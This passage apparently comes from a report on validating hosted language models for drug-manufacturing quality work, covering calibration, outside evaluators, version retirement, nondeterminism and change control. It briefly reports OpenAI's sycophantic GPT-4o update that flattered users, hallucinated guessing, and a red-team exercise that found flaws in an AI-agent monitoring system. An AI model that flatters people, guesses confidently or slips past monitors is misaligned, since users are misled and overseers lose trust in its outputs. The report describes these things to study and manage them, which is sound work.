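A manufacturer can test the model's stated reasons by changing the input. If the sorter's stated reason for marking a report urgent is residue, someone can delete the sentence about residue and run the report again. If the report is still marked urgent, residue was at least not the only reason. The same method can find influences missing from the stated reasons. Suppose the company takes 200 reports, swaps only the supervisors' names, and sees 12 categories change. Before attributing the changes to the names, it should run the unchanged reports twice, since a model's answer can vary even when the input doesn't. If only one or two categories change between those two runs, the names very probably matter. An inspector can read these results without trusting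 the model's explanations, though they don't explain any single decision, which the draft calls for.

It also helps to have the sorter quote the passage it relied on. A reviewer can then check in seconds whether the passage exists and supports the category, though nobody can be sure that the passage led to the answer.

### Confidence scores

When a language model files a report under cleaning, the probability it gives to the word "cleaning" can be an unreliable score for the draft's "undecided" flag. If the model has already written three paragraphs arguing for a cleaning fault, "cleaning" is almost certain to be the next word, however bad the argument. Some hosted services also don't return these probabilities.

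A company also cannot assume that a model will flag questions it can't answer. OpenAI's article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compared two OpenAI models on short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models answered about the same share of questions correctly, but one made almost three times as many errors. A buyer who looked only at correct answers would have picked the worse model for a drug plant. OpenAI attributes the errors to training and benchmarks that reward a lucky guess but give no credit for "I don't know".

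A score that is badly calibrated can still be useful once the manufacturer has measured how it behaves on real reports. Say the sorter gives 500 of them a score, and experts then mark the answers:

| Sorter's score | Reports | Average score | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 300 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 120 | 88% | 70% |
| Below 0.80 | 80 | 60% | 55% |

The usual summary, called the expected calibration error, weights each gap by its share of the reports:

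(300/500) × 2 + (120/500) × 18 + (80/500) × 5 = 6.3 percentage points

Most of that comes from the middle row, where the sorter's confidence is much higher than its accuracy. The manufacturer could send every report with a confidence below 0.95 to a person. That is 40% of the reports, so the saving in labour is smaller than a vendor might claim. Of the 300 filed automatically, 12 would still be wrong, and someone must check how many of those errors were serious. The manufacturer would then need to test the threshold on new reports, because it chose the threshold to fit these.

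If the service doesn't give probabilities, the company can run each report five times and use the level of agreement as the score. It has to calibrate this score in the same way, because a model can make the same mistake all five times.

### Outside evaluators in place of customer audits

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a developer that can't admit 18,000 customers' auditors could admit one team that reports to everyone. Anthropic says some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it gives outsiders deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. In October it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they examine.

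METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In its review of the next edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Few suppliers of laboratory software publish audit findings like these.

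Reviewers with access to a developer's systems can also find faults that its documents don't show. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise at OpenAI in October 2026, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research attacked the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The hardest case for this approach is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They saw internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving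 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

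A reader who has only the public evidence can conclude little. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it was free to publish. He may well be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider can't assume that seeing it would settle the question.

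A drug company could not use evidence this heavily redacted to validate its own process. The company could not examine the evidence itself or show it to an inspector, both of which EMA expects trial sponsors to be able to do. It would be relying on METR's reputation, which is reasonable when deciding whether to worry about AI research speeding up, but is weak support in a validation file.

Not all of METR's work is like this case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Other reviews are thinner. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few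 of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. A reader who sees only "independently evaluated" can't know whether the evaluation took ten business days or eleven weeks.

The scope of METR's work limits its use to deployers more than secrecy does. METR studies whether AI could escape control or speed up its own development, and it has not been asked about deviation reports. Its work therefore suits the hazards that view three assigns to developers. For the sorter, the outside evaluator worth paying would be the industry body with 300 private reports.

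METR takes no fee for these assessments, but unlike a financial auditor, it has no legal right of access and needs the developer's consent. This could give it a reason to be lenient so that it is invited back, though its reviews so far give no sign that it has been.

### Stating the assumptions, as car-part suppliers do

Car manufacturers faced a version of this problem with microchips. A chip maker designs a processor before it knows whether the part will control brakes or windows, so it can't test the part for its final use. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, has had a procedure since 2011 for such parts, known as "safety elements out of context".

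1. The supplier assumes a use, and with it the safety requirements the part will have to meet.
2. It designs and tests the part against those requirements.
3. It hands over the assumptions together with the evidence, usually in a safety manual.
4. The carmaker, or whoever integrates the part, checks every assumption against the real vehicle.
5. If one does not hold, somebody changes the part, changes the vehicle, or shows that the difference is harmless.

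For example, a processor may be unable to detect that its own clock has stopped. The supplier would then state in the manual that it assumes the vehicle has a separate watchdog circuit, which resets the processor if it stops sending signals. A carmaker that leaves out the watchdog can still buy the chip, but the supplier's safety evidence no longer covers the resulting system.

The failure of the first Ariane 5 in 1996 shows why step 4 matters. The rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. One calculation assumed that a value related to sideways speed would fit into 16 bits. The Ariane 4 flights were good evidence for that assumption, but only on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster, so the value overflowed and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

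A language-model developer could write the same kind of statement, as in the invented example below. The last column shows what the manufacturer of the deviation sorter might find.

| The developer's evidence assumes that | What the developer supplies | What the manufacturer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The customer uses the named version, at the stated precision and settings | Test results for exactly that version | Holds, if the service reports the version with every answer |
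| Inputs are English text of up to 3,000 tokens | Accuracy by language and length | Fails. Three reports in ten are in Danish |
| The model has no tools | Safety tests run without tools | Holds until someone connects the batch database |
| Inputs do not discuss dangerous organisms | The rate at which safeguards block harmless biology text | Fails. Contamination reports name bacteria |
| A person checks each answer before anyone acts on it | Tests of the model as an adviser | Fails. The sorter decides which reports people read first |
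| Nobody treats token probabilities as the chance of being right | Calibration results on public tests | Holds, if the company measures its own threshold |
| The customer's tests are not in the training data | The cut-off date, and a promise not to train on customer inputs | Holds for reports written after that date |

Each failure shows the manufacturer what work it needs to do. For the biology safeguard, the manufacturer runs every old contamination report through the sorter and counts the refusals. For the human check, it either has someone skim all the reports daily or produces its own evidence to support unsupervised sorting.

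The Danish reports need their own pass mark. Suppose the sorter misses 1% of serious English reports, and 30% of serious reports are in Danish. The overall rate would stay at 4% even if the Danish rate were as high as:

(4% − 0.7 × 1%) / 0.3 = 11%

A company that looked only at the average could approve a system that misses one in nine serious reports from its Danish plant.

The comparison with chips is imperfect. A processor has a fixed set of instructions, and its maker can use physical tests to estimate how often it will fail. A developer has no such figure for a model, and the customer's prompt partly determines what the model does. No statement could list every assumption that matters, because the developer doesn't know some of them either.

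Developers could also be tempted, in a way chip makers mostly aren't, to assume that a qualified person checks everything and that no important decision depends on the output. The statement would then be true but useless. A chip maker that wrote this would lose its customers, because carmakers need parts with evidence for demanding uses. Drug companies are a small part of the market for language models and can't apply that pressure alone, but they have some choice of developer and can buy from those that disclose more. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and answered six questions that no other company did, so the others withhold at least some information by choice.

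## Does the evidence stay valid when the model changes?

All evidence about a model, whoever collected it, describes the model as it was when tested. A drug company that relies on that evidence a year later assumes that the model that sorts its deviation reports still behaves like the one that was tested.

The industry calls this condition the validated state. Drapeau describes it as a claim about continuity, meaning that the old evidence still counts because the system running tomorrow is closely enough connected to the one that produced it. Companies use change control to find out when that connection is no longer close enough. When someone proposes a change, the company judges whether it could affect product quality, patients or data, and retests as much as that judgement requires.

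In draft Annex 11, PIC/S asks companies to control every change to a system's hardware, software or configuration, and to validate the system again after a significant change. In periodic reviews, they should also assess the combined effect of changes and look for unrecorded ones. The draft's contract clause on testing new versions "prior to release" serves the same purpose.

This requires notice of the change, an identifier that distinguishes one version from another, and enough time to retest. A laboratory usually has all three for its laboratory information management system. For example, when the vendor releases version 8.2, the laboratory might test it on a spare server for three weeks while everyone stays on 8.1 until the tests pass. With a hosted model, the developer owns the server and decides when the model changes.

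### Pinned versions and how long they last

Developers sell fixed versions of their models. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one snapshot of the model, and Anthropic releases any update under a new ID. OpenAI offers dated versions, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. A customer that requests one of these versions by name is "pinned" to it.

The alternative is an alias, a name that the developer points at whichever model is current. In January 2026 Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and in May it moved the alias to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A validated system should not use an alias, because the customer would be agreeing in advance to changes it knows nothing about.

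A deployer can pin a model version only until the developer retires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. An older edition of that page, *Model Deprecations*, gave 60 days as an exception for the little-used Claude 1 family. As of May 2026, Google announced retirement dates for models on Google Cloud once the next stable version was out. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists recent changes to the Gemini API, a separate service through which Google also sells Gemini.

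| Service | Promised notice | Recent case | What later requests get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 60 days | An error |
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised models. Previews may get only 2 weeks | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 3 months | A refusal |
| Gemini API | Varies by model | Gemini 4 Argon, 14 days | An answer from another model |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its own minimum for generally available models. It allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but gave no such reason here.

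Sixty days' notice gives a drug manufacturer little time to test a replacement model. If its plant produces ten serious reports a month and it wants to test only on reports written after the replacement's release, it will have 20 by the deadline. Even with a perfect score on those 20, the replacement could have a miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The company therefore has to reuse stored reports or start testing each successor when it comes out, instead of waiting for the retirement notice. Anthropic makes the second option easier by publishing an earliest retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. A company that spends the first four months validating the model can count on using it for about eight months.

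Fine-tuned models are in a worse position. OpenAI retires them together with the base model, so a sorter built on GPT-4.1 stops working on 14 January 2027. The manufacturer could not simply repeat the fine-tuning on a newer model, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service and existing customers can't create new jobs from 6 January. OpenAI has also made its evaluation platform read-only, so customers that kept their regression tests there have had to move them. Some customers may be able to keep a retired model running by arranging to buy dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team.

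### Another model under the old name

If requests for a retired model return an error, that is inconvenient, but the manufacturer learns that its validated system has gone. The Gemini API often sends the requests to another model instead. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it announced in its change log that requests for that model were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October. On 1 December Google announced that from 15 December it would send all requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google advises customers to check their settings first, but existing software will keep working, so a manufacturer may not notice that the model in its validated system has been replaced.

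Google warns that Carbon may do more reasoning on complex tasks, which can make answers slower and more expensive. Its announcement does not cover how often each model guesses when it should answer "unsure", which matters more for a sorter.

Suppose that 100 of the plant's 1,000 reports are too vague to categorise, and that the old model wrongly assigns a category to 4 of them while its replacement does so for 11. A retest on 300 ordinary reports could easily miss this difference. About 30 of the reports would be vague, and the expected number of these errors would rise from 1.2 to 3.3, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The test set needs far more vague reports than an ordinary sample contains.

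View one has no trigger for this situation, because the manufacturer has modified nothing. It is also likely to recur. Releasebot lists three more Gemini 4 models (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) that Google released between 10 and 18 November, within six weeks of Argon. Fully validating each one would take longer than the time between releases.

### Changes that no version number records

A pinned model ID guarantees only that the weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that it can change the software around a model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour under the same ID. For example, a stricter safety classifier might start blocking reports that name bacteria, but the version number in the manufacturer's log would not change.

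In consumer products, even the model can change without a new name. OpenAI describes one example, its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update, which finished rolling out to ChatGPT users on 25 April, made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests and trials with users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

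A plant whose staff pasted deviation reports into ChatGPT would have used a different model for those few days, and no version number would have shown the change. Customers who pinned a dated version through OpenAI's programming interface should have kept the old behaviour. But OpenAI did not find the fault before release, despite having advantages that outsiders lack. This suggests that change control should give little weight to a developer's assurance that an update is small.

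*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of what customers receive. Suzuki built 70 prompts from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters. For each prompt, the model had to judge whether the documents met a requirement, answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote its evidence. He tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform, and sent every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days.

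Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. That difference could be chance, but the full text of its answers varied on 31 prompts through one route and 2 through the other, a difference too large to be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label all five times within each day, but its label changed from the first day to the second on one or two prompts, depending on the route. A company that tested it for only one day would have called its labels stable. A validation record should therefore name the route as well as the model, and the test should run over several days.

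### Frozen weights, repeatable outputs and reliable performance

People often use "the model hasn't changed" to mean any of three different things.

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | The numbers inside the model stay the same | Compare checksums of the weight files |
| Repeatable outputs | The same input and settings give the same output | Send the same request many times |
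| Reliable performance | The model is right on the inputs it will meet, however people word them | Score it on real reports, with repeats and rewordings |

A customer of a hosted model cannot check whether the weights have changed, but it can check whether outputs are repeatable and performance is reliable. Reliable performance is what protects patients. Draft Annex 22's limit to static, deterministic models concerns fixed weights and repeatable outputs, which are easier to define than reliable performance but do not guarantee it. A model with both properties could still misclassify the same contaminated tank as a "paperwork error" every time.

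A system can also be reliable without producing identical output each time. Drapeau points out that drug companies already validate cell-based potency assays, which measure a medicine's strength by its effect on living cells and never give the same figure twice. The company establishes how much the results vary, sets limits, and monitors whether the assay stays within them. By the same principle, a sorter that always picks the right category would pass even if it worded its reasons differently each time.

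A test that runs each case once can make a model look more reliable than it is. Suzuki sent one of his prompts to Claude Opus 5.5 five times in a day, and it answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. At most one of those labels can be right, and a single run would have recorded only one of them. The model's label changed within a day on 11 of the 70 prompts when they were run through Anthropic's service.

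How much this matters depends on whether the errors fall on the same reports each time. If a sorter read every report five times, with a 97% chance of being right on each reading, it would be right all five times on only about 86% of reports (0.97^5). If it always failed on the same 3% of reports, it would be right all five times on the other 97%.

The sorter may therefore fail next month on a report it handled correctly during validation, even if nothing has changed. The manufacturer can measure this by running each test report five times, along with two or three rewordings, and counting it as a pass only if every answer is right. Five runs are still a weak test of any single report because, as Suzuki notes, five identical answers rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run. The results are more informative across hundreds of reports.

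### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model gives each possible next word a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, *T*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If "cleaning" scores 2, "clerical" scores 1, and these are the only candidates, the model picks "cleaning" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. That probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At zero, the software picks the highest-scoring word, so the output should be the same every time.

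In practice, a model often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt, because computers round. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model scores possible next words using enormous numbers of such sums. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. The last digits of a score can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling. This changes the model's choice of word only when two words are nearly tied, but each word influences the next, so one changed word can alter the rest of the answer.

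Many customers can no longer set the temperature. Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated it in July. Of Suzuki's fourteen combinations of model and route, eight rejected a temperature of zero and the four from Google ignored it. Twelve of the fourteen changed at least one label over the two days. When Suzuki turned down the models' reasoning, more prompts changed label than before in seven of the eight cases where he could do so.

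Batch-invariant inference fixes this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Suzuki ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on his own server and sent it the 70 prompts from eight senders at once. With ordinary software, the full answer varied on 58 prompts and the label on 5. With batch-invariant software, all 350 answers were identical, and the run took 18% longer. Not every model he tried could run in this mode, and the guarantee holds only for one hardware and software configuration. When he moved his complete system to a different Nvidia chip, 34 of 776 labels changed. Other components vary too. Rebuilding a widely used search index from the same data changed the results of 3 out of 33 searches, so a sorter with retrieval might fetch different past reports after routine maintenance.

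Suzuki works for the company that sells the system he tested, and nobody outside the company has reproduced his results. He is careful not to overstate them, though. He measured repeatability and did not test whether the answers were correct.

Repeatability is still useful for change control because it lets a company attribute any difference after a change to that change. Through OpenAI's service, two runs of GPT-6 Luna on the same prompt gave different labels about 10% of the time. If the sorter behaved like that, a before-and-after test on 300 reports would show about 31 different labels even if the sorter had not changed. The manufacturer would have to run both versions several times to distinguish a real effect from this variation.

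### Running open weights in-house

A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers comes closest to a traditional validated state. Nobody else can suddenly retire or replace the model, and the company can check all three properties. It can also reproduce an old decision for an inspector if it keeps the weights, the software and a working chip of the same type. Suzuki recommends archiving drivers and software images with the records, but companies must keep some records for longer than the hardware lasts. European rules require makers of medical devices to keep technical documentation for at least ten years.

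The company takes on work that the developer would otherwise do. It needs engineers to run the servers, and it must watch for security flaws because draft Annex 11 also calls for patching them promptly. Every patch changes the system. If the company postpones patches to keep the sorter unchanged, then under the draft it should isolate the server from networks and the internet where relevant. Isolation is easier for a sorter than for most software, since a sorter needs only the reports and a list of categories.

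Self-hosting also means giving up the strongest proprietary models. Whether this matters depends on the test results. If staff miss 4% of serious reports, a hosted model misses 1% and an open-weight model misses 2%, the open-weight model is good enough and far easier to keep validated. If it misses 6%, it is worse than staff, and its stability doesn't make up for that.

### Contracts that give notice

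The clause in draft Annex 11 about testing new versions is easy to write into a contract with a LIMS vendor. A developer with thousands of customers can partly satisfy it by running the old version alongside the new one for some months, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Their published policies do not promise notice of changes to filters and serving software. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for that notice, and for a promise that requests to a retired model will fail instead of going to another model. The second promise should take a developer almost no effort to keep.

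Requiring advance notice of every change would be a mistake. If a developer discovers that its model is giving useful advice on nerve agents, it should tighten the filter that day, even if its drug-industry customers have validated the current version. Under view three, this is the developer's duty, and it conflicts with the deployer's wish for a frozen system. A reasonable contract would let the developer make urgent safety changes at once and report them within a day or two, so that customers know to rerun their tests.

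Buying through a cloud company can change a model's retirement date, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate, but it does not give the customer more control over that date.

### Automated regression tests

When the manufacturer isn't notified of model changes, it has to detect them from the outside. Drapeau says that a change-control trigger nobody can observe is just "a hope". The manufacturer can create its own trigger by running a regression test on its fixed set of past reports every night, not only after its own changes.

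Suppose a tightened filter begins to block 2% of contamination reports. If the manufacturer runs 50 different stored contamination reports through the sorter each night, the chance of seeing at least one blocked is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

After three nights and 150 reports, it is 95%. The sorter handles live reports in the meantime, so a blocked report should go straight to a person.

Running such tests is cheap. Suzuki's experiment on commercial services took at least 9,800 requests, some with documents of 500,000 characters, and cost him about $1,300. Most of the expense is expert time, because experts have to keep adding cases as products and equipment change. A regression test finds only the kinds of change it was written to detect. OpenAI ran many tests before the GPT-4o update, but none for sycophancy.

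### Pre-approved change plans

If a new model version arrives every few months, a company can save time by deciding in advance how it will respond. The FDA already allows this for AI in medical devices. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it asks the device maker to describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test and release them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

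A device maker plans its own changes, whereas the deployer of a hosted model cannot know what the next version will be like. The deployer's plan therefore has to start from the kind of event and the test results. No regulator would need to authorise it for the sorter, because in GMP the company's own quality unit approves changes to such systems. It might look like this:

| Event | What the company runs | What the sorter does meanwhile |
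|---|---|---|
| Nightly test finds a difference under the same version | The full stored set, several times over several days | Suggests labels only, while a person reads every report |
| New version released, old one still available | Both versions side by side, with extra serious, vague and Danish reports | Keeps using the old version |
| Forced switch before testing is complete | The same tests, serious reports first | Suggests labels only until the new version passes |
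| New developer, or a new use for the sorter | A new validation | Keeps to its existing use |

The quality unit sets the pass marks, including a separate limit for serious reports, before anyone sees the results. With the stored set and the software ready, testing a new version might take a week instead of several months, so even Google's 14 days would be workable. The plan also has to specify who reads the reports if the sorter fails. A plant that has reassigned those people will be under strong pressure to accept whatever version is available, with only the pass marks to stop it.

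## A worked division of duties for one model in four deployments

A manufacturer that pays for a hosted model will probably find uses for it beyond the deviation sorter. The example below uses the same model in four places at one plant. The example was invented for this report, and no company or regulator has endorsed its scores.

- The summariser is the model as supplied. Staff paste in a closed deviation report and get half a page for the monthly quality meeting. The full report stays on file, and anyone who wants to act on a summary has to open it.
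- The triage assistant adds a system prompt and retrieval. It reads each new report, fetches similar past ones and proposes a risk class: minor, moderate or serious. A specialist reads the report and confirms or changes the class.
- The training writer is a version of the model that the manufacturer has fine-tuned on its own procedures and investigations. It drafts training material for operators, and a trainer checks each draft line by line against the approved procedure.
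- The batch agent is a scaffold that lets the model read production data and write entries in batch records, which document how the plant made each batch. The company reviews these records before it releases a batch for sale.

### Category and risk rank the uses differently

Under the mapping in view one, the summariser is GAMP category 3, the triage assistant is category 4, and the training writer and batch agent are both category 5.

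*Removing the Frustration from Functional Risk Management* (Reid, Wyn and colleagues, 2025) gives scales for the three risk scores. Severity is high if a failure directly affects patients, product quality or data, medium if it does so indirectly, and low if the failure hardly matters. Probability initially depends on the software category and is low for a standard product, medium for a configured one and high for custom software. Detectability is high if a check is designed to catch that specific failure, medium if a careful general review would find it, and low if it is unlikely to be found.

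GAMP combines the scores in two grids, which amount to adding points. The first grid combines severity and probability, each counting 1 point for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. A total of 5 or 6 puts the function in risk class 1, a total of 4 in class 2, and anything less in class 3. The second grid combines risk class (3 points for class 1, 2 for class 2 and 1 for class 3) with detectability (3 points for low, 2 for medium and 1 for high). A total of 5 or 6 means high priority, 4 means medium, and anything less means low.

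ISPE's *Achieving & Maintaining GAMP 5 Compliance* describes how a machine supplier scored three software modules, two of them for machine control, and the scores give the same three priorities. The function that writes recipe values to the audit trail was very mature, so it was unlikely to fail. But it still got high priority, because a wrong value would corrupt the record and only a targeted check would find it.

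| Use | GAMP category | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 3 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Triage assistant | 4 | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training writer | 5 | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Batch agent | 5 | High | High | Low | High |

The two orderings rank the triage assistant and the training writer differently. The training writer has the higher category, but its errors reach a product only if the trainer overlooks them and an operator then follows the training material. If the triage assistant classifies residue in a tank as a minor fault and the specialist agrees, the next batch may go into a dirty tank.

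They disagree because category affects only one of the three scores, and not very reliably. Reid and colleagues say the categories "should not be taken literally" as a guide to failure. Twenty lines of custom code may be safer than a large configured system.

If the trainer starts to skim, though, detectability falls to medium and the training writer becomes high priority too. The difference in severity is therefore a stronger reason to do more assurance work on the triage assistant, since it doesn't depend on anyone checking carefully.

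Reid and colleagues want process owners to rate severity and people who understand the technology to rate probability. For a hosted model, the people who understand the technology best work for the developer, and they have never seen this plant's reports. The manufacturer should therefore treat the ratings in the probability column as first guesses and replace them with test results.

### Which uses draft Annex 22 would exclude

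Draft Annex 22's ban on language models in critical uses would exclude the batch agent, because a wrong entry in a batch record is itself a data integrity failure.

The draft would probably exclude the triage assistant as well, even if the manufacturer argued that a specialist makes the decision. PIC/S included rules for models that only inform a human decision in an annex about critical uses, so having a person make the decision evidently doesn't make a use non-critical. The summariser and the training writer could still be used, provided that qualified staff take responsibility for the output. The draft would therefore permit a category 5 system and forbid a category 4 one.

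The manufacturer could redesign the triage assistant so that the specialist chooses a class before seeing the model's output, and the model then generates arguments against that choice. *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It* (2025), an article based on expert interviews, recommends using language models this way in deviation work, as devil's advocates and not as decision makers. The redesign would strengthen the case that the use is not critical, though an inspector might still disagree.

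The exclusion may still soften before the text is final. In June, EMA (2026) expected to publish the annex in early 2027.

The United States has no such exclusion, but the FDA does expect human clearance. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the April warning letter about AI-written production records, required an authorised member of the quality unit to review and clear any AI output the firm uses in such work. The letter binds one small firm and mainly concerns documents. If an inspector applied the same reasoning to the batch agent, somebody would have to clear every entry, and the agent would save much less labour.

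The letter also shows why the training writer's drafts need to be checked for omissions. The firm had distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process, and told inspectors that it did not know of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. A trainer who compares each line of a draft with the procedure will catch a false statement but may miss an omission, so the trainer should also check that each step of the procedure appears in the draft.

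### Who does each task and who answers for it

The table gives one reasonable division of duties for all four uses. It assigns work on the model to whoever controls the model and has the information needed, and all other work to whoever is using the model.

| Task | Who does the work | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing, for example for weapons advice | Developer, before release | Developer, to AI regulators |
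| Misuse safeguards | Developer filters requests. Manufacturer controls its staff's accounts and the agent's permissions | Each for its own controls |
| Assumptions of use | Developer writes them down. Manufacturer checks them against each use | Developer for their accuracy, manufacturer for the check |
| Task testing | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, to GMP inspectors |
| Reviewer testing | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, to GMP inspectors |
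| Monitoring | Developer looks for faults and misuse across customers. Manufacturer tracks errors in each use | Developer for the service, manufacturer for its process |
| Change notice | Developer gives notice. Manufacturer decides what to retest | Developer to its customers, manufacturer to inspectors for whatever version it runs |
| Incident reporting | Both | Manufacturer to medicines regulators, developer to AI regulators, and each to the other |

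One party can be responsible for doing a task while another has to answer for it. Suppose the developer changes a filter but fails to give notice, and the triage assistant stops processing reports that name bacteria. An inspector will still ask the manufacturer why nobody looked at the reports. The manufacturer may be able to claim against the developer if the contract promised notice.

The training writer needs one extra test. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or make it sycophantic, so the manufacturer should compare the tuned model with the original on requests unrelated to training material. The manufacturer is responsible for any damage because it chose the fine-tuning data, but the developer holds the weights and may have to make the repair.

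Real chains often include a third party. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, distinguishes providers, integrators, deployers and overseers. An integrator builds the retrieval, prompts, tools and interfaces around someone else's model. The review finds that deployments routinely lack a named, accountable person or body, so the manufacturer should put a job title next to each task in its own copy of the table.

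If a software firm builds the batch agent, that firm is the integrator. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, suggests that whoever implements an agent should own its tools, retrieval settings and logs. The drug company would remain accountable for the intended use, the suitability of the data, the training of users and the decision to accept the remaining risk. The drug company therefore has to show that the agent's entries are correct, though the integrator can show that they go into the right field.

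Each of the three views would change the table:

| Task | View one: effort follows modification | View two: whoever uses it validates it | View three: duties follow control and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Developer, and manufacturer again for the training writer and batch agent | Manufacturer, where a capability affects its use | Developer, including for misuse by strangers |
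| Misuse safeguards | Developer, and manufacturer for the two modified uses | Manufacturer, inside its own plant | Developer, and manufacturer if it weakens them |
| Assumptions of use | Developer's statement covers most of what the summariser needs | Manufacturer writes its own requirements | Developer owes every customer a statement |
| Task testing | Manufacturer, most for the training writer and batch agent | Manufacturer, most for the triage assistant and batch agent | Manufacturer, with known failure modes from the developer |
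| Reviewer testing | No extra duty, because people are not software | Manufacturer, wherever it relies on a reviewer | Manufacturer, because it controls the reviewers |
| Monitoring | Manufacturer, more for modified uses | Manufacturer, in proportion to possible harm | Both, and they share results |
| Change notice | No duty if the manufacturer has changed nothing | Manufacturer has to obtain it by contract | Developer owes it without a request |
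| Incident reporting | Whoever made the faulty change | Manufacturer, to medicines regulators | Both, also to each other |

Under view one, the plant would spend more on testing its training material than on testing the software that rates contamination reports, which is hard to defend. But of the three views, only view one makes fine-tuning a reason to check the training writer's refusals. A company that looked only at the stakes would probably skip that test.

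The views differ most clearly in cost when it comes to change notice. Under view two, a manufacturer with little bargaining power pays for nightly tests to detect changes the developer already knows about, while under view three the developer sends one message to all its customers.

### A test plan for the triage assistant

The claim to prove is that the triage assistant rates fewer than 1% of serious reports too low. If it missed exactly 1%, the chance of getting through *n* independent serious reports without a miss would be 0.99^n. The manufacturer needs the smallest *n* that brings this below 5%:

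0.99^298 = 0.0500 (just above 5%)

0.99^299 = 0.0495

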